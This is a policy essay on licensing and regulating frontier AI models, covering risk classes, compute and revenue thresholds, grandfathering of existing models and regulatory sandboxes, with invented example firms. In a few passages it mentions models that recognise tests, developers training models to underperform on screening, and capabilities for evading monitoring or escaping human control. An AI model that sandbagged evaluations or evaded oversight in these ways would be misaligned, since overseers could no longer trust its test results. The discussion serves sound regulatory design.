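Class III devices, such as those that keep someone's heart beating, are more dangerous when they fail, so their higher rate doesn't mean that premarket approval makes devices worse. The figures suggest that the FDA puts most of the riskier devices in the right class, but they can't show how many faults a fuller review of class II devices would have caught. According to Rogers, the Institute of Medicine considered the 510(k) process insufficient to assure safety.

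The sorting also has gaps. Thirteen of the 80 devices in Zuckerman's count were in class III but still went through the easier route. The FDA had never required full applications for some device types sold before the 1976 device law.

### Three classes for frontier models

A similar AI law could combine a register, a waiting period and a licence. To sort the models, testers could switch off their safeguards and run the experiment from the licensing section, which measures how much a model adds to what novices can do with a search engine. The limits below, 10 and 20 percentage points of extra success, are illustrative. A real law would also need tests for hacking and for escaping human control.

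| | Register | Waiting period | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models | Clearly below 10 points | Clearly below 20 points | All others |
| Before release | File and proceed | Wait 30 days, with one possible extension | Wait for approval |
| Safeguards | Basic security and incident reports | Also filters and customer checks from a published list | Also conditions set for the model |
| Publishing the weights | Allowed | Needs a licence | Needs a licence |

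"Clearly" means the whole margin of error lies below the limit. Suppose testers recruit 400 novices for each group, and 10% of those using only the search engine succeed.

| Model | Success with the model | Likely range of the increase | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linnet, a speech translator from a company with 40 staff | 12% | −2 to 6 points | Register |
| Dunmore's general assistant | 24% | 9 to 19 points | Waiting period |
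| Heron, an incumbent's research agent | 41% | 25 to 37 points | Licence |

Dunmore's risk class depends on the size of the test. With only 50 people in each group, Dunmore couldn't show that its model was below 20 points, so it would need a licence. The authority should therefore run the large test itself and charge challengers little or nothing. Otherwise, a company could end up in the strictest class because it couldn't afford a larger test.

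The scheme also needs a De Novo route. Suppose Linnet can operate laboratory robots by voice, and no official test covers that. Its maker could propose a test and some safeguards, and officials would have 60 days to decide on a class. Later developers could use the same test, so the first company would be paying to help its competitors. It would probably also wait longer than they would, as Stern found for new types of device. The authority could spare the first company the expense by paying for new tests that other developers will need.

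### Moving a model up or down

A model should move to a higher risk class if it scores above the limit when testers retest it with better tools. A new jailbreak might also justify a move if the jailbreak scored highly on a scale like the one Anthropic proposed. After a serious incident, officials should retest the model at once before deciding whether to move it, since the model may have contributed little to the incident.

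A larger test could move a model into a lower risk class by narrowing the margin of error. Better defences could also lower a model's class. Heron, for example, would be less dangerous if software companies repaired the kinds of flaw it can exploit.

A year without an accident is much weaker evidence. A model with a 1% chance of contributing to a disaster each year would still have a 99% chance of a year without one. A harmless model would be certain to have such a year, so one safe year would barely help officials tell the two apart.

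The hardest case is a model whose abilities people can already get elsewhere. If anyone can download an open-weight model as capable as Dunmore's, delaying Dunmore protects nobody. But if officials always compared a new model with the most dangerous one available, a single reckless release would lower the standard for everyone. Officials could instead keep measuring models against a search engine, and allow an exception when a freely available model gives people the same help. The exception should be public and cover only abilities already available.

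Decisions to move a model between risk classes have to be quick. The FDA took nearly a decade to move soft contact lenses to a lower class, largely because it relied on manufacturers' proprietary data. An AI office could review each class limit every six months and answer a developer's request within 30 days. It should also publish every move. Congress already requires the FDA to do this each year, according to the FDA's *Overview of Medical Device Classification and Reclassification*.

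### Where models differ from devices

The FDA classifies a device partly by its intended use, to the point of treating soft contact lenses for daily wear as a different type from those for extended wear. Dunmore could state that its model is for customer service, but a user could still ask the model to find flaws in a bank's software. The scheme therefore has to classify a general model by what it can do.

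Sorting by stated use works better for products built with AI than for general models. *Certified Safe* notes that by May 2024 the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI or machine learning. A hospital tool that looks for tumours in scans has a clear purpose, and its maker can test whether it succeeds. The FDA could keep regulating such tools while an AI office dealt with the general models they are built on.

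General models can also become more capable after release as users find better ways to prompt them, connect them to new software or, if they have the weights, train them further. Testers should repeat their tests every few months with the best tools then available. Developers can move a hosted model to a stricter class by adding safeguards or limiting access, but nobody can do that once the weights are published. Before publishing weights, a developer should have to pass a version of the test in which experts first try to improve the model.

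Equivalence is the part of the device system least useful for AI. Two models with the same test scores may fail in different ways, and even the same underlying model can carry different risks with different safeguards, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A new entrant would also struggle to compare its model with an incumbent's, because it can't see the incumbent's unpublished test results.

Small differences can also add up. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced 77 meshes back through the older products their makers had compared them to, and found 771 such links among 477 meshes. Suppose an AI office treated a model as equivalent if it scored within three points of an earlier one. Five steps from Dunmore's 14 points could lead to a model that added 29, far above the licence limit, even though every developer had followed the rules. Comparing each new model with a fixed baseline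 would prevent this.

A developer near a limit also has a strong reason to game the test, as it would under a licence. If a licence took 60 days and the waiting period 30, a model that scored just above the limit would lose 21% of its value instead of 11%. Officials should keep the test tasks secret and retest some models without warning after release. A developer that hid an ability should temporarily lose access to the faster routes. These measures might still miss a model that has learned to recognise tests, so officials shouldn't treat a low score as proof of safety.

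### An FDA for AI

Some people want an agency modelled on the FDA. *Certified Safe* argues that approval regulation deserves serious consideration. Approval makes sense where one mistake could kill many people, because the developer knows the most about its model and profits from releasing it. A permanent agency would also see evidence from every developer, so it could notice a danger that several had missed.

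*Certified Safe* recommends that the government do all this in stages. It makes three urgent recommendations and four more that governments should seriously pursue before they apply approval regulation to frontier models. This order seems right, since an agency that issued licences before it could test models well would mostly cause delays.

Supporters of approval also argue that it can help new companies by making customers trust unfamiliar products. Rogers's results are evidence against this, at least for well-understood devices. If approval had helped newcomers more than it hindered them, fewer would have entered the market when the FDA relaxed its rules, but many more did. Trust may matter more for new and dangerous products, which the study didn't cover.

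The lack of agreed standards, which Guha and colleagues stressed, is a more basic objection. A device company can run a clinical trial to find out how often an implant fails, but no test can yet show how often a general model fails. Supporters can reply that the agency could begin with the few dangers it knows how to test for, and leave most models on the register.

That answer depends on the agency moving models out of the strictest class once people understand them better. The contact lens case suggests that officials may be slow to do so, since the public is more likely to blame them for an accident than for a delayed product. Congress could make each class limit expire after 12 months unless the agency published evidence for keeping it. An understaffed agency might then lose a limit it still needed, so Congress should allow one short extension and require the agency to begin its review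 six months before the limit expires.

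## Setting size exemptions and compute thresholds

Testing every new model carefully would be slow and expensive, so legislators usually start with two filters that need no testing. These are the computing power used to train the model and the size of the company, measured by revenue, spending or both. Legislators use computing power to estimate what a model can do and revenue to estimate what a developer can afford, but both filters put some developers in the wrong group.

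### Where the lines are

| Rule | Model line | Company line |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois, basic duties | Over 10^26 operations | None |
| The same states, large developers | Over 10^26 | Over $500m revenue in the previous calendar year |
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 | None |
| FRONTIER Act bill, all frontier developers | Over 10^26 | None |
| FRONTIER Act bill, large developers | Over 10^26 | Over $50m revenue and at least $1bn AI spending in 36 months |
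| FRONTIER Act bill, very large developers | Over 10^26 | Over $5bn revenue and at least $10bn AI spending in 36 months |

Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, developers' revenue and spending are recalculated on the first day of every month. Large developers must have a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit and register. Very large developers must also hire a licensed private verifier. As introduced, the bill prints its compute threshold as "10✖26", which is 260 operations, but the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* gives the intended figure, 10^26.

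The EU sets no company-size threshold, but it gives small firms some relief. Under the AI Act's preamble, they should have simpler ways to comply, and the EU's code of practice may exempt them from some reporting commitments. They must still meet the Act's main safety duties. The EU generally counts a company as small or medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. An independent lab with 200 staff and no sales would therefore qualify even if it held billions in cash.

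EU law also depends less on its compute threshold than the American laws do. The Commission can classify a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk on other evidence, such as its number of users, and can raise or lower the threshold.

### Four firms under each rule

Dunmore, the hypothetical challenger with 80 staff, has three invented competitors. Calder has raised billions from investors and sells nothing. Tarn sells a popular model that it trained very efficiently. Oriel is a typical incumbent. The last row uses Ball and Ramakrishnan's example threshold of $1 billion a year in AI research spending.

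| | Dunmore | Calder | Tarn | Oriel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model (operations) | 1.2 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^26 |
| Revenue last year | None | None | $900m | $20bn |
| AI spending last year | $60m | $3bn | $1.1bn | $18bn |
| AI spending over 36 months | $150m | $6bn | $2bn | $40bn |
| **Three states** | Basic duties | Basic duties | Nothing | All duties |
| **EU AI Act** | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
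| **FRONTIER Act bill** | Lowest step | Lowest step | Nothing | Highest step |
| **$1bn spending rule** | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |

Calder has spent 40 times as much as Dunmore, yet in America it would owe the same duties. The states look only at revenue, and the federal bill requires a company to pass both the revenue test and the spending test. If Calder uses its model only in-house, for research, it might have no revenue for years. It would then not have to report on the risks of internal use, because only large developers owe those reports, even though the duty was written for companies that use a powerful model without selling it.

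If Calder launches on 1 March and takes in $10 million a month, its revenue will reach $60 million by 1 September, making it a large developer under the federal bill. It would then have 90 days to publish its framework, arrange an audit and register. California would still treat it as small, since $120 million a year is far below the state's $500 million threshold.

Congress could fix this by dropping the revenue test from the middle step, which would still leave Dunmore exempt. A company that has spent $1 billion on AI in three years can afford an auditor, so it doesn't need the protection the test is meant to give young companies. If the extra duties cost $5 million a year, they would add 1.5% to the company's average annual AI spending.

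### Frontier models below 10^26

Tarn is the harder case, and it may not be unusual. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that some of these models set performance records. Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms, which lets developers get more ability from the same computing power.

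The laws count reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. Anthropic's figure apparently counts it too, according to a clarification on Twitter cited in a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). The post also quotes Anthropic's remark that many models used "considerably less" than 10^26.

Anthropic probably remains a large frontier developer, because one model above the threshold is enough. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the same thread, guesses that the Mythos and Fable models used more than 10^26 operations. But most duties in the state laws apply only to a developer's *frontier models*. If a Claude model used 7 × 10^25 operations, California would not require a transparency report when Anthropic released it or an incident report if it escaped, though the company might provide both voluntarily.

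A developer that stays below the threshold, such as Tarn, has no obligations. Under the FRONTIER Act bill, the emergency power to suspend a dangerous model would not cover its models either. Officials would have to use export controls or another general law, as they did with Anthropic in June. The bill might also stop states from regulating these exempt developers, because it would bar states from placing new transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic frontier risks.

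Officials would also struggle to find developers that exceed the compute threshold without telling anyone. Kaplan writes that public estimates of Claude's training compute have usually been too high. Nesov had guessed 3 × 10^26 operations for the Opus 4 models and cut the estimate after Anthropic's disclosure. If a close observer can make a several-fold error, officials can't rely on published estimates to enforce the threshold and need the developer's training records.

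### A line that can only go up

A compute threshold becomes both too broad and too narrow over time. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford 10^26 operations, so the law covers developers far from the frontier. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so dangerous models fall below the threshold.

The FRONTIER Act bill would let a Commerce Department official raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The official would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and choose the level that best captures the models and developers posing catastrophic risk, taking improved algorithms into account. If that review showed that the compute threshold of 10^26 was too high, the official would have to ask Congress for a new law to lower it.

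Suppose the compute needed to reach the same ability falls by two-thirds each year, which is roughly the gain Nesov guesses the newest training methods gave in 2026.

| Start of | Compute needed to match a 10^26 model from 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 10^26 |
| 2027 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2028 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 2029 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

By the first two-year review, a developer could match the original model with about a ninth of the compute. A year later, the compute needed would fall below the EU's threshold too.

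In October the venture capitalist David Sacks attacked a draft federal bill, written by Anthropic, that would set the compute threshold at 10^25. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks thinks some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He is right that a fixed threshold of 10^25 would cover more start-ups every year. But his post also asked whether 10^25 is still the frontier. Judging by Kaplan's disclosure, some of the best models of 2026 used less than 10^26, so covering them requires a threshold well below that.

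How much a low compute threshold harms start-ups depends on what it requires of developers who cross it. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP that triggers a one-page notice costs them little, but the same threshold for a licence could shut out Dunmore. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic's draft would allow blocking only for models that threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A start-up whose model posed far less risk than that would have to file paperwork, but its model couldn't be blocked.

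Congress should let the Commerce Department raise or lower the threshold with 180 days' notice, the minimum the bill already sets for increases. California's yearly review of its definitions is slower because the legislature has to pass any change. Both governments risk entrenching a bad rule if they act early and leaving people exposed if they wait, as Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*. An adjustable threshold makes an early mistake easier to correct.

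### Would another measurement work better?

Kaplan was replying to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to use *pretraining loss* instead. This measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Pachocki suggested that each lab commit not to go below certain levels until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

Unlike compute, loss reflects improvements in algorithms, but it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. Radar Digital gives Kaplan's example of three Claude Sonnet models, versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, which had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but a much lower score, 137 against 149. A legal threshold based on loss would have treated o3 as the less advanced model.

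Companies also measure loss on different collections of text, so a regulator couldn't compare their figures unless they all had to use the same one. Kaplan adds that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which might bring its own alignment and safety risks. Anthropic proposes judging finished models by their capabilities, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new AI they do themselves. Outside evaluators would have access to the labs' internal processes. These measures are more closely tied to the danger, but they require the testing that a threshold was supposed to avoid.

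### Stopping just short

Any cut-off gives companies a reason to stay just below it. The best-known evidence comes from France, where firms with 50 or more workers had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits, and follow a formal plan before mass layoffs. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found far more French firms with 49 workers than with 50 between 1995 and 2007.

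"Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution" estimated that French labour laws that apply from 50 employees cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour would. The damage to the economy was larger than that figure may suggest, because productive firms stayed small and hired fewer people. The estimated loss was about 3.4% of GDP with France's rigid wages, and would have been 1.3% if wages could have fallen freely.

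The same thing could easily happen with a compute threshold. A developer decides in advance how large a training run will be, and a model's ability rises slowly with compute. A company planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations could cut it by 6% and avoid every duty in the three states. The model would be almost as capable, so safety would not improve.

Developers could also get below the 10^26 threshold by counting differently. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations on its main training run and 1.5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, a total of 9.5 × 10^25. It also used 0.4 × 10^25 to repeat work after a hardware failure, and 0.3 × 10^25 to generate training data with another of its models. Including those brings the total to 1.02 × 10^26. Ball and Ramakrishnan list both items among the questions a compute rule has to settle, and warn that states may settle them differently. They also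 expect regulators to respond to gaming by auditing training runs, which takes up everyone's time without making any model safer.

An ambiguity in the FRONTIER Act bill could hurt newcomers in particular. The bill counts the original training run together with any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". On one reading, a start-up that spends $50,000 adapting a downloaded model becomes a frontier developer if someone else used 2 × 10^26 operations to train the original. The European Commission's guidelines avoid this by generally treating a company that modifies a model as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. An American statute could adopt the same fraction.

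French-style bunching is less likely at a revenue line. Suppose crossing $500 million costs an AI company $5 million a year in audits and staff. If its sales are growing by 50% a year, it would have to turn away $250 million of business to avoid that $5 million expense. Delaying an invoice is much more tempting. A company with $495 million in sales by mid-December could bill a $10 million customer in January instead and remain exempt for another year. The FRONTIER Act bill checks the total every month, so delaying an invoice by a month would put off the duties by only about a month.

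Economists could see the bunching in France because they had data on every firm. Five or ten frontier developers would be too few for such a pattern to show. Officials would have to ask each company for its original plans for a training run and compare them with the run it carried out.

### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan think these problems are reasons to stop basing laws on models. Their main example is OpenAI's o1, which appeared in September 2024, shortly before California's governor vetoed an earlier bill with a threshold of 10^26 operations. OpenAI had improved o1 mostly through reinforcement learning and by giving it more time to work on each answer, not through a much larger training run. The small version, o1-mini, was almost certainly below the threshold, yet it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Within months, another small model,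 o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in both subjects.

A compute threshold also doesn't account for how developers combine models. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a hundred small models working together are really less dangerous than one large one. A company may also pair a skilled general agent with a weaker model that knows a lot about pathogens, even though neither might look alarming on its own.

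Research spending changes more slowly than training methods, and a legislator can understand it without knowing how training works. A threshold of $1 billion a year would exempt Dunmore and cover Calder and Tarn. No one would have to decide when an updated model counts as new, because each company could report at regular intervals on everything it had built. Companies might try to split their spending among subsidiaries, but courts and bank regulators already know how to treat related companies as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that this would be obvious with so few frontier developers.

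They also describe a hybrid that would need only a small change to existing laws. A company that uses more than 10^26 operations to train one model, or spends $100 million on the compute for one, would have duties covering all its risky activities. This would solve most of the problem that Kaplan's figures show in Anthropic's case, since the company's smaller models would be covered along with its largest. Tarn would still not be covered unless it spent $100 million on a single training run.

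A spending threshold works best for dangers that appear first at the leading companies, such as a model that sabotages its developer's research. Those companies will probably keep spending more each year, so they will stay above the threshold. It works badly for a danger that begins at a fixed level of ability. If a model that can help a novice make a pathogen costs $1 billion to develop in 2026 and a third as much each following year, it would cost about $111 million in 2028. A $1 billion threshold would still cover the leading companies, but smaller companies could build the pathogen model without being covered.

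### Dangerous models from small companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if dangerous abilities spread far behind the frontier, company-based rules will still be necessary but may not be enough, and they have no "very good answer" for the rest. Strict limits on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' help. They most favour a large investment in protecting critical infrastructure from attack.

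That investment would help under any legal threshold, but it doesn't help an official who learns that a company like Dunmore is about to publish a dangerous model. California may soon go much further. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations on 18 November for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

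Applying a shutdown power to everyone is reasonable, since it will never affect a harmless start-up. Requiring everyone to undergo independent testing at every stage is harder to justify. If it cost $2 million per model, Dunmore would spend 12 days' worth of its budget on each one, but a company with five staff might have to close. Whether California's plan is a serious obstacle to entry will depend on how much testing the baseline requires of a model that shows no sign of danger.

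Defenders of size exemptions can reply that small companies usually reach a new ability after the leaders do. By then officials have seen it in an incumbent's model and know what to look for. This is a good argument for examining the leaders first and most closely, but officials still need the right to examine smaller companies' models. Kaplan's figures also make the delay less reassuring, because a challenger may need much less computing power to catch up than legislators assumed.

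A short screening test would give officials that right at low cost. Any developer training a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations would have to give the authority access before release, whatever its revenue. The authority would run the test free of charge and finish within two working days. Dunmore would use about $330,000 of its cash in that time. Only a worrying result would lead to the larger experiment with novices and, if necessary, to a stricter risk class. The heavier company-wide duties, such as audits and reports on internal use, would depend on spending.

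Ball and Ramakrishnan object to triggers based on dangerous abilities because they would give a developer a reason not to investigate its own model. The objection is weaker if the authority does the testing and must test every model above a low threshold, since a developer then gains nothing by remaining ignorant. A developer could still deliberately train its model to do badly on the screening test, so that test would need the same protections against gaming as a licensing test.

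Even this would miss some dangerous models. A person who downloads an open-weight model and removes its safeguards may use almost no compute, earn nothing and spend a few hundred dollars. No practical size threshold would cover that person without also covering thousands of students and hobbyists. The original developer is the only party officials can realistically reach in time, and they have to do so before the weights are published.

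## Deciding what happens to existing models

When a new rule takes effect, some companies will already be selling models it covers. Lawyers call it *grandfathering* when the rule exempts those models or gives the companies longer to comply. A legislature has four main choices, and how much they matter depends on the tier.

| Existing models | Under notification or registration | Under licensing |
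|---|---|---|
| Exempt for good | The incumbent saves some paperwork | The incumbent keeps selling while a challenger waits for approval |
| Must comply by a deadline | Both file, the incumbent later | The incumbent sells during its review; the challenger can't |
| Reviewed at the next major change | The incumbent files when it updates | The incumbent chooses when to face a review |
| Reviewed at once | Both file in the same month | Everyone joins one queue |

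Filing costs so little that there is little reason to exempt old models. New York's register covers any large developer that operates a frontier model, so it includes developers whose models are already in use. Under a licensing system, the decision to exempt existing models or not determines who may sell.

Reviewing every model at once could also hurt challengers, even though it sounds like the fairest option. Suppose ten developers have four models each on sale, and each review takes four people a month. Ten testers would need 16 months to review all 40, and a newcomer's application would have to wait in the same queue. Staggered deadlines would shorten the queue, especially if the authority kept some testers free for first-time applicants.

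Grandfathering can also protect a small company. If Dunmore launched its only model a month before a licensing law took effect, an immediate ban on unlicensed models would leave it with nothing to sell.

### What the EU and Congress have chosen

The EU AI Act's bans on the most harmful practices apply to every AI system, whatever its age, according to a European Commission (2025) FAQ. General-purpose models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. An amendment in July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) still gives the same date for these models.

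The two extra years give older models only one more year without the risk of fines than new models get, because the Commission couldn't fine any developer under these rules until August 2026.

The exemption for *high-risk systems*, such as software that screens job applicants, could last much longer. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the rules for these systems will now start on 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their makers change them substantially, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that once a company has lawfully sold one unit, it may keep selling units of that type as long as the design doesn't change. In principle, a company could therefore still be selling a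 2027 design in 2037.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, also mixes approaches. Large developers would have a year to register and to publish a safety framework covering all their frontier models, old and new. They would need a transparency report only for new or substantially modified models. Emergency orders could stop any frontier model, regardless of when it was released.

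### Old cars and old power plants

Environmental laws have for decades set stricter rules for newer products. *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) surveys the evidence on such rules. They are popular partly because it is often cheaper to build pollution controls into a new plant than to add them to an old one, and because it seems unfair to change the rules after a company has invested. Existing companies also like them because strict standards for newcomers keep competitors out, and future companies can't lobby against the rules because they don't exist yet.

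The rules also keep old equipment running. Suppose an old power plant earns $50 million a year before upkeep, which now costs $30 million a year and rises by $2 million each year. Its owner will close it after ten years, when upkeep equals earnings. If a strict rule for new plants discourages construction and pushes up electricity prices, the old plant might earn $56 million a year and stay open for 13 years.

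American air-pollution law has kept old plants in use longer by regulating new ones more strictly. Since the 1970s, its New Source Review programme has required new plants to use the best available pollution controls, while old plants need them only after a major modification that increases emissions. Stavins cites a study by Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue, who found that environmental regulation raised the age of power plants by more than 22% between 1969 and 1983. They mostly found no significant effect of plant age on emissions, so the harm to air quality is less certain than the delay in replacing plants. However, another study found that utilities ran new coal plants less than old ones because the required equipment made the new ones more expensive to operate.

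The rule can also burden new technology that is already clean. Some small gas turbines supply both heat and power and emit very little, yet they had to add pollution controls. By one estimate, the controls cost more than $25,000 per ton of pollution removed, at least 25 times as much as cutting it at existing plants.

With cars, the effect was temporary. Gruenspecht estimated that stricter American standards for new cars in 1981 cut sales by 2% to 5% over five years, as people kept their old cars longer. Carbon monoxide emissions were about 1% higher over the first four years than they would have been without the standards. By 1990 they were 4.5% lower.

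Adding a safeguard to an old AI model can be cheap, because a company that hosts its model can install one filter for all its customers. This weakens the usual cost argument for exempting existing models. A new AI model may also be more dangerous than an old one because it is more capable, whereas new cars are cleaner than old ones. Keeping people on old models could therefore reduce some risks, though it would also keep weaker safeguards in use.

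A legislature can limit exemptions for old models to duties that are hard to meet retroactively. Developers could start reporting incidents and securing weights immediately and have a few months to test their models, but they can't change how they guarded a training run that has already finished.

### Devices from before 1976

The American medical device law of 1976 let companies keep selling devices that were already on the market. It also let later companies use an easier route to market, the 510(k), by comparing their new devices with those older ones, which might never have gone through a full safety review.

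This exemption helped newcomers as well as incumbents, because any device company could cite a competitor's old product. With power plants, by contrast, only the owner of an old plant benefits from its age. Safety suffered, however, because some high-risk devices kept using the easier route for decades.

If an AI law lets an incumbent keep selling an exempt model, it could also let a challenger release a new model without waiting. The new model would need comparable safeguards, and a short government test would have to show that it was no more dangerous than the exempt model was when the law took effect.

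### Do models last long enough for this to matter?

Stavins expects exemptions to do more damage when products last longer. A coal plant can run for decades, while developers replace AI models within months. If a model's earning power halves every six months, it falls to a sixteenth in two years, so an exemption for one unchanged model would soon be worth little.

That also makes a long deadline very generous. A model launched just before the EU's cut-off would earn about 94% of its lifetime income before it had to comply in August 2027.

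Even a brief advantage for an incumbent could matter to Harrow, the challenger that has to launch within about four months of finishing its first model. The incumbent's exempt model would be most valuable during those months.

Developers may also rush to release unfinished models before the law takes effect and improve them afterwards. Congress could prevent this by exempting only models that were on sale when the bill was introduced.

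The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) invited developers whose models were still in training on the cut-off date to explain how and when they would comply. The Commission promised to give particular consideration to companies that had never sold a systemic-risk model in the EU. That should help new entrants, but officials decide how much help to give.

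### When an update becomes a new model

An exemption for an existing model can outlast that model if the law treats each new version as the same model. How the law defines a major change therefore matters more than the length of the compliance deadline.

| Rule | What ends the old treatment |
|---|---|
| EU, original developer of a general-purpose model | A new large pre-training run |
| EU, another company modifying the model | Generally, using more than a third of the original training compute |
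| EU, high-risk systems | A significant change in design |
| FRONTIER Act bill | A significant change in how the developer deploys the model that calls for a new risk assessment |
| US power plants | A major modification that increases emissions |

The EU guidelines treat everything the original developer does to a model after pre-training, the first stage of training, as part of that model's *lifecycle*, and the 2027 deadline covers the whole lifecycle. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) reads this to mean that later development by the original developer never creates a new model. Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act Any Clearer with Respect to GPAI Models?* (2025) finds support for the argument that updates keep the 2027 deadline, but considers the question not fully settled. It also notes that earlier drafts applied the one-third test to original developers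 too.

Suppose an incumbent used 3 × 10^25 operations to train an exempt model and published the weights. If the incumbent then adds 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, the result still counts as the old model. If Harrow downloads the original and adds 1.2 × 10^25 operations, it passes the one-third mark and becomes responsible for a new systemic-risk model. Harrow must comply immediately, although it did less extra training than the incumbent.

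Developers can improve a model a great deal without repeating pre-training, as Kaplan's comparison of three Claude Sonnet versions showed.

Developers constantly compress, merge and retrain their models, so the Commission defines a model broadly to make them keep assessing the risks. This works well for models the law already covers, but when a model is exempt, the broad definition also exempts later improvements that officials have never examined. To avoid this, a law could use a broad definition when imposing duties and a narrower one when granting exemptions.

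Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025), published before the guidelines, proposed extending the exemption to every modified version, whoever made it. The law firm argued that a small company can't properly document its changes if the original developer doesn't have to provide documentation. This is persuasive for minor changes, most of which the one-third test already excludes. For major changes, the exemption would let companies avoid a new law by building on old models.

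The FRONTIER Act bill has a different gap. Its examples of a substantial modification are letting users fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding a feature. A developer that made its model much better at hacking but offered it in the same way might argue that the deployment hadn't changed. Officials would have 180 days after the law passed to write more detailed criteria, which should include a rise in dangerous abilities.

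A definition of modification can also be too strict. Under New Source Review, an efficiency upgrade could bring an old power plant under the rules for new ones, because a more efficient plant might run more often and emit more in total. Some owners avoided such upgrades, and others went to court over whether their work was routine maintenance. An AI developer might likewise put off repairing a safeguard if the repair could end the model's exemption. The law should therefore let exempt models, like licensed ones, receive safety repairs without a new review.

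### One licence rule, two companies

Suppose a law requiring a 90-day licence review takes effect on 1 January 2028. It exempts models already on sale, and their later versions, until the developer begins a new pre-training run. A licensed model needs another review whenever an update makes it substantially more capable.

Oriel, the hypothetical incumbent with $20 billion in revenue, has an exempt model. On 1 March, Oriel finishes an update to that model and Harrow finishes a new model that is equally capable and dangerous. Both companies finish a further improvement six months later.

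| | Oriel's exempt model | Harrow's new model |
|---|---|---|
| First version on sale | 1 March | 30 May |
| Next version on sale | 1 September | 30 November |
| Cash spent waiting for the first sale | None | $180m |
| Lifetime value each version loses | None | 29% |

The first wait is the most dangerous for Harrow because the company has no other income yet. After that, it can sell its previous version during each review, but its newest version will be off the market for about three of every six months. Oriel has the advantage of avoiding these waits for as long as it can improve its model without a new pre-training run.

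If the exemption instead covers only the version on sale on 1 January, Oriel can keep selling that version, but its March update needs a review, so both companies launch on 30 May. Harrow still spends $180 million while it waits, but it no longer loses customers to an equally good model that has not been reviewed. The public is also safer, because officials examine both models.

Oriel might try to avoid the review by dividing its update into small steps, so officials should measure every update against the January version.

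### Weights that are already public

A legislature has fewer choices for models whose weights have been published. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to recall a model from the market (European Commission, 2025). A recall could end sales of a hosted model and stop a developer offering further downloads, but it can't delete the copies people already have.

An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act bill would cover modified versions of a dangerous model and later models trained largely on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew of the order and acted together with them. Someone unaffiliated with the developer who had already downloaded the weights and worked alone could keep using the model.

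A law should therefore not require developers to do the impossible. The EU guidelines don't require developers to retrain older models where they can't undo what they did in the past, but do require them to disclose and justify such gaps. A licensing law could let copies of an old open-weight model stay in use and still require a licence for a more capable successor. It should also require the developer to test the published model and tell the authority what the model can do. If the model is good at breaking into hospital networks, officials can warn the hospitals even though they can't recall the weights.

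## Using sandboxes to offset the burden

Exemptions for old models help companies that already have such models. A government can help newcomers more directly by making its rules easier to comply with. The most popular way to do this is a *regulatory sandbox*, a supervised scheme in which selected firms test products under relaxed rules or with direct help from the regulator.

### From application to exit

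Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) announced the first sandbox in November 2015 for companies that bring new technology to finance, such as a start-up with an app that moves people's savings to whichever bank pays the most interest. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) describes how the sandbox works.

1. *Application.* The start-up must show that the app is a genuine innovation, that British consumers would benefit and that it needs the FCA's help. It also needs a test plan and a way to compensate customers if something goes wrong.
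2. *Selection.* The FCA admits about 25 firms in each of two rounds a year and gives each a case officer.
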